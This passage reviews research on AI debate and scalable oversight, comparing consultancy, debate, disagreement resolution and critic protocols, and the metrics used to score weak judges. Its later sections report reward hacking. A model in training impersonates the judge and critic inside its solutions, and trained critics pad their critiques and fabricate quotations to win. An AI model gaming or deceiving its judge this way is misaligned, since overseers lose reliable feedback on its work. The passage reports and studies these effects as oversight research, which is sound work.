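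| Questions | Single consultancy | Ensembled consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy came from the judge seeing both cases. On hard questions, seeing both cases accounted for 5.3 of the nine points, and debate itself accounted for the other 3.7.

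The signal detection model used earlier predicts much of this pattern. If a judge is right 73.5% of the time with one impression, the model predicts 81% accuracy when she can compare two of the same quality. If she is right 56.7% of the time with one, it predicts 59%. Both predictions are within about two points of the results for ensembled consultancy. A second impression is therefore enough to explain a good part of the gain that an experiment would attribute to debate if it compared debate only with single consultancy.

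### Disagreements between two experts

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, the wrong answers came from the experts' own mistakes. The experts were pairs of strong models that answered multiple-choice questions independently, and the researchers kept a question only if exactly one model in the pair was right. This left 620 items from GPQA, SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed on 367 of them, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking disagreed on the other 253. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

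In the debates, each expert defended its original answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, the researchers' alternative to debate, the experts listed the points on which they differed, decided who had the better argument on each, and could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the result. Accuracy, averaged over the judges, question sets and pairs of experts, was 19.6% for the unaided judge, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

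One item shows how debate can help. The task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to say which of five values is an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, as did the judge, GPT-4o mini, when it answered alone. In the debate, GPT-4o argued that 3 × 7 + 3 makes 24, and Claude replied that this leaves a 7 unused. The judge chose 3/7 after reading the debate.

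The averages do not show that such exchanges were typical. The unaided judge had to choose from all the options, which number four in GPQA, up to ten in SuperGPQA and at least five in Humanity's Last Exam. Blind guessing would average about 18% across the three sets, so the unaided judge's 19.6% was little better than guessing. After a debate, the judge has seen two answers, and the researchers' filter ensures that one of them is right. A judge could therefore ignore every argument, pick one of the two answers at random and score 50%. The average score after debate was slightly lower than that.

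The researchers also ran the protocols on a smaller sample in which each expert was right about half the time. The table gives the average of the 12 results for each protocol.

| How the answer is chosen | All 620 items | Rebalanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, with all the options | 19.6% | Not reported |
| One of the two experts at random | 50% | 50% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% | 42.4% |
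| Judge after double consultancy | 57.0% | Not reported |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% | 58.8% |
| Always the better expert | 64.6% | About 50% |

A user who always followed the better expert in each pair, without reading any arguments, would have scored 64.6% on the full set, which is higher than the score for either protocol. This strategy requires knowing which expert is better, but past test scores would often be enough. On the rebalanced sample, the strategy does no better than chance, while disagreement resolution still scored about nine points above chance. The rebalanced result is therefore better evidence for disagreement resolution than the full-set result.

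However, this result is mostly evidence about the experts. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, the judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Its accuracy was therefore almost the same as the share of questions on which the experts agreed on the right answer. A judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer adds little protection when the experts agree on a wrong one.

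Debate's scores below 50% need a different explanation. On items from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o mini was right only 35% of the time after debates between one pair of experts and 33% after debates between the other, each about three standard errors below 50%. The most likely reason is that an answer that misled a strong model also appeals to a weaker one. If so, the judge might have done even worse choosing between the two answers without any arguments. Suppose the judge, choosing alone from all the options, picks the right answer 20% of the time and the mistaken expert's answer 30% of the time. With the same relative preferences and only those two answers to choose from, it would be right 40% of the time. A debate that raised this to 49% would have helped, even though the score would still be below 50%.

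The researchers could have measured how much debate helped the judge by showing the unaided judge only the two disputed answers. Kenton et al. and Khan et al. did this, so their unaided and debate scores are comparable. Without that baseline, the disagreement experiment can only compare protocols with each other. Double consultancy, which had no rebuttals, scored eight points higher than debate in this experiment. Arnesen et al. found that debate did as well as double consultancy or better, but they had trained their debaters and used a different question set, so it is hard to say when rebuttal helps.

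### Pairs of true and false statements

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of changing options by writing each question as a pair of statements from the beginning. One pair is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and later concluded that such flights were not viable. The researchers matched the statements in each pair in length and detail to remove cues that often reveal the right answer. No specialist checked the statements. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 filled the roles of debater and consultant.

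The full experiment, published in October 2026, collected 507 human judgements in five conditions. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged alone on the same pair, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below 50%, which exaggerates the gain. If everyone in it had chosen their final answer by tossing a coin, accuracy would have risen by almost nine points. The final score of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so on its own it could be luck. The pattern of switching is more convincing. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the true statement (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the false one (11%). Coin tosses would have made both rates about the same. In consultancy, the two rates were 41% and 44%, so people switched often but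 were about as likely to move to the false statement as to the true one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

Another 232 people read a debate and gave a second answer before discussing it with others. When they are combined with the 92, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure of 16 points, but the final score is now three standard errors above chance. This result is also more informative than the one from the disagreement experiment, because these judges saw the same two statements before and after the debate.

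Language models gained less. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had less to learn from the debates than people did. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, which fits the results of Kenton and colleagues. This does not explain Gemma's large drop, which suggests that debate can persuade a weak judge to abandon answers it would otherwise get right.

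### What a choice between two answers leaves out

In these experiments, one of the two answers is always right, but when models disagree in practice, both may be wrong. Suppose that two experts are each right on 30% of a set of five-option questions, a plausible rate for the models of late 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the distractors. They would disagree on 79% of the questions, and both would be wrong in 47% of those disagreements. A judge who picked one of the two answers at random would then be right in 27% of the disagreements, instead of 50%. A good judge would often have to reject both answers. In the disagreement experiment, however, rejecting both was always a mistake, because the researchers had removed every question on which neither expert was right.

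The guarantee also helps the debater who opposes a wrong answer. In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, if the first debater chose wrongly, its opponent was left with the right answer. Without a list, the opponent would have to notice the mistake and work out why the answer was wrong. Elasky and colleagues test this with proposer-critic debate.

Assigning sides can also affect how well a model argues for each answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded four models' positions on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, then had the models debate both sides. The models were more persuasive when defending their own position. These questions have no right answers, but if the same is true of factual questions, then when two copies of a model debate a question the model would have answered wrongly, the debater with the wrong answer has the advantage.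 Those are the questions on which people most need the judge's help. An average over all questions can hide this problem if the model is usually right. Researchers can check for it by reporting results separately for questions the model would have answered correctly and those it would have answered wrongly, as Kenton and colleagues did for open debate.

The judge also has to work out what the question writer had in mind. Because some questions were ambiguous or mistaken, Michael and colleagues told their judges to choose the answer that the writer had marked as correct. The debaters considered the marked answer fully arguable in 10% of debates and at least partly wrong in another 3%. Judges and debaters could therefore gain by thinking about how people write such questions and what mistakes they tend to make. When someone asks a model her own ambiguous question, there is no marked answer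 to guess. The right reading depends on why she is asking, which a debater who knows only the question and two fixed answers cannot take into account.

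## Oversight experiments on answers the model writes itself

In proposer-critic debate, the proposer writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list of options, and the critic may attack or endorse it before the judge rules. On the nitrogen problem, a critic of the answer 2.89 J/K could object that "total" includes the surroundings, and would not have to defend 0 or any other answer. The judge would then have to decide whether the objection is sound.

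When the model writes its own answers, the wrong ones are its own mistakes, but the researcher loses control over how many are right. The share of right answers, which is also the accuracy of a judge who accepts every answer, depends on the model and the questions, and it changes if the model is still being trained.

### Scoring a judge who could accept everything

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, show how hard it can be to beat that score. They gave 192 people four questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model had chosen its own answers, though from two options rather than in free response, and was right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew that it was right most of the time and could question it for as long as they liked. They were right 71% of the time, but would have scored 75% by always following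 the model.

The published figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Participant sided with the model | Participant chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (576 cases) | 473 | 103 |
| Model wrong (192 cases) | 120 | 72 |

The participants would have been more accurate if they had given the same verdict on every answer. But they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they sided with the model in 82% of the cases where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. Two measures other than accuracy show this ability.

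Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". For "right", precision is the share of those verdicts that were correct (473 of 593, or 80%), and recall is the share of right answers that received that verdict (473 of 576, or 82%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), or 0.81. For "wrong", precision is 41%, recall is 38% and F1 is 0.39. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.60. Someone who judged every answer "right" would get 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", for a macro-F1 of 0.43.

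The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells at once. If a and b are the right answers the judge accepted and rejected, and c and d are the wrong answers she accepted and rejected, it is

(ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. For a judge who accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0. The participants' coefficient is 0.20.

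The two measures differ in how they treat guessing. If 75% of answers are right, a judge who rejects a quarter of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, 7 points higher than if she accepted everything, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Her Matthews coefficient is still about 0. A small gain in macro-F1 may therefore mean only that a judge has stopped giving every answer the same verdict.

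Accuracy is still the right measure for a user who wants as many correct answers as possible and minds both kinds of mistake equally. Based on these figures, such a user should follow the model. Accuracy is a poor measure if the verdicts are used to train the model, because the model can't learn from a judge who rewards every answer equally by accepting them all.

More time did not solve the participants' problem in a second study, where Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes per question researching online whether GPT-4's written answers were correct. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with research tips from the model and 74% without them, and the model was again right 75% of the time. Their confidence in the model's answers rose after the research, even when those answers were wrong.

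### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether an independent critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a program is right if it passes a set of tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, where every cell must be correct. The judge saw the problem and the whole answer.

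The same model served as proposer and critic, and this setup was compared with open consultancy, which has no critic. The last column of the table, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
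|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

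The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy.

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. This is evidence that the judge's verdicts had not merely become less uniform, which could in principle produce a gain of that size, because random rejections would have included right answers too. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It tended to reject right answers when it saw them without any argument, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more right answers.

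A critic can supply evidence that a proposer defending its own answer does not, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that contradicts the rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first objection. Without the later rebuttals, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Every model they tested was better at checking answers than at writing them, but that isn't enough for debate to help. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic took part.

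The condition is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate would still have ranked the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten, and the researchers looked at more than one measure. Both parts of the condition were also unmet in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either part alone is enough. The researchers call the condition a hypothesis and note that differences in general ability might also explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't.

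The judge may also have contributed little. In the successful pairings, its macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so the researchers could have obtained labels of about the same quality from the critic alone. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might mislead, but nobody had trained this critic to win, and it was free to agree with the proposer.

### Training a model against a weaker judge

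In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model scores another model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this.

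They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems alone and was not trained further. It voted eight times on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The model in training also played the critic, which received the remaining share. The judge never saw the reference answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

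They compared three kinds of training:

- With no critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%.
- With a critic, it peaked at 74.7%.
- With rewards based on the reference answers, it peaked at 77.3%.

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of what the model lost by learning from a weak judge instead of the truth. This estimate is imprecise because the 77.3% figure comes from a single training run. If the true value were 75.9%, the bottom of its estimated range, the critic would have recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

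The results after accuracy peaked matter more than the two-point difference, because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when the peak has been reached. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's Matthews coefficient declined steadily. The model had learned to write comments into its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

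Slower learning may explain part of this stability. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. A model that learns more slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. But slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak, and the proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training without getting worse afterward.

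The researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second solution to the same problem, so that the judge compared the two and rewarded the one it thought was better. The model hacked this version faster than the one with a single solution. Comparing two answers protects a judge if good writing helps both equally, as in the earlier signal detection example. But in training, the more persuasive solution wins, and both may be wrong.

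With exact-answer questions, the judge had to rule on the final answer, but a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. A critic who exposes the fault has not shown that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem anyway. This removes some of the advantage of debate, which is supposed to let a judge settle a long argument by checking one small part of it.

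### Critics who exploit the judge

The critic gains whatever the proposer loses, so it has a reason to attack correct answers too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. All three limits kept the game balanced, but a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

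One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Rebuttals can therefore help in training, even though they added nothing in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, where no one had trained the critic to bluff.

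Wells and colleagues ran a similar training experiment in 2026 with a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. They point out that the set-up differed from theirs, because the model could already solve most of its problems, which came from the easier MATH set, and had a tight limit on its reasoning. The word limit on critiques in Kenton and colleagues' experiment may also help explain the different results, since their own critics came to dominate without one.

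A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose that 70% of answers are right, and a judge swayed by harsh critiques accepts only 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 55% of the time, compared with 70% if it accepted everything. Yet a right answer is four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training pushes the proposer towards right answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, argues for this reason that researchers should measure the proposer's accuracy as well as the judge's.

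In its own 2026 experiment, the group approximated the effect of training without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique. Choosing the highest-scoring of n solutions imitates a proposer that has learned to write solutions the judge scores highly, and a larger n imitates more training. The 28 problems were programming tasks, grid puzzles from an earlier ARC set, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

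On the programming tasks, choosing solutions for the judge's approval lowered their accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Also choosing the most damaging critiques, instead of using ordinary ones, made no measurable difference. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and the group draws no firm conclusion about whether optimising the critic is useful.

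Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, report that in preliminary runs a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because a critic may need to learn only when the proposer is learning too. Training can produce a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, but choosing among 50 solutions to one problem can't.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a correct verdict can rest on a false argument. In the problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M points long, and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step. The program has to compute the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. One proposed solution used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives 20 for two arms of length two and matches the sample in the problem.

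A weak critique contained no case in which the formula breaks. A stronger one used two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and gave the right number as 4. The judge then put the chance that the program was correct at about zero. The group presents this as a successful counterexample, but 4 is also wrong. The right number is 5, because the walker takes one step out and one step back, then makes on average one wasted two-step trip from the centre before the step that reaches the other point. The program was faulty and the judge was right to reject it, so the judge's score would not show that it had accepted a false calculation.

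### Beyond problems that a machine can check

These experiments are closer to ordinary supervision than debates between two supplied options are, but those with a separate critic all used programming, puzzles or mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Even those checks can be faulty. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another programming set, the arguments revealed that the tests for some problems did not match the problem statements.

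These subjects may also make the critic look more useful than it would be elsewhere, because a judge who could not solve the problem may still be able to check a failing input or a mismatched cell. A layperson has no comparable way to settle a dispute over legal authorities.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers some evidence from other sciences, although its questions were multiple-choice and it had no separate critic. One model gave an answer and defended it, and a second model questioned the first before accepting or rejecting the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioning, the results depended heavily on the question set. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet kept its first answer. On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted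 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

If every outcome other than acceptance counts as a rejection, Haiku's verdicts on the second set were correct 60% of the time, but their Matthews coefficient was slightly below zero. Sonnet answered only 19% of those questions correctly, so rejecting every answer would have been correct 81% of the time. A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning, did better on the same questions, accepting 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggests that Haiku may have challenged only the claims it partly understood because it lacked the knowledge to check difficult ones.

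The judges in the experiments with a critic were also all language models, so it is hard to say how people would have done. In the two-statement debates described earlier, Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their mistakes more readily than weaker models did. People might also be swayed less than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by a long critique, or more by a confident one. Testing this would require experts to write exact-answer questions in subjects such as chemistry or law, a model to answer them, and non-experts to judge each answer after reading a critique.
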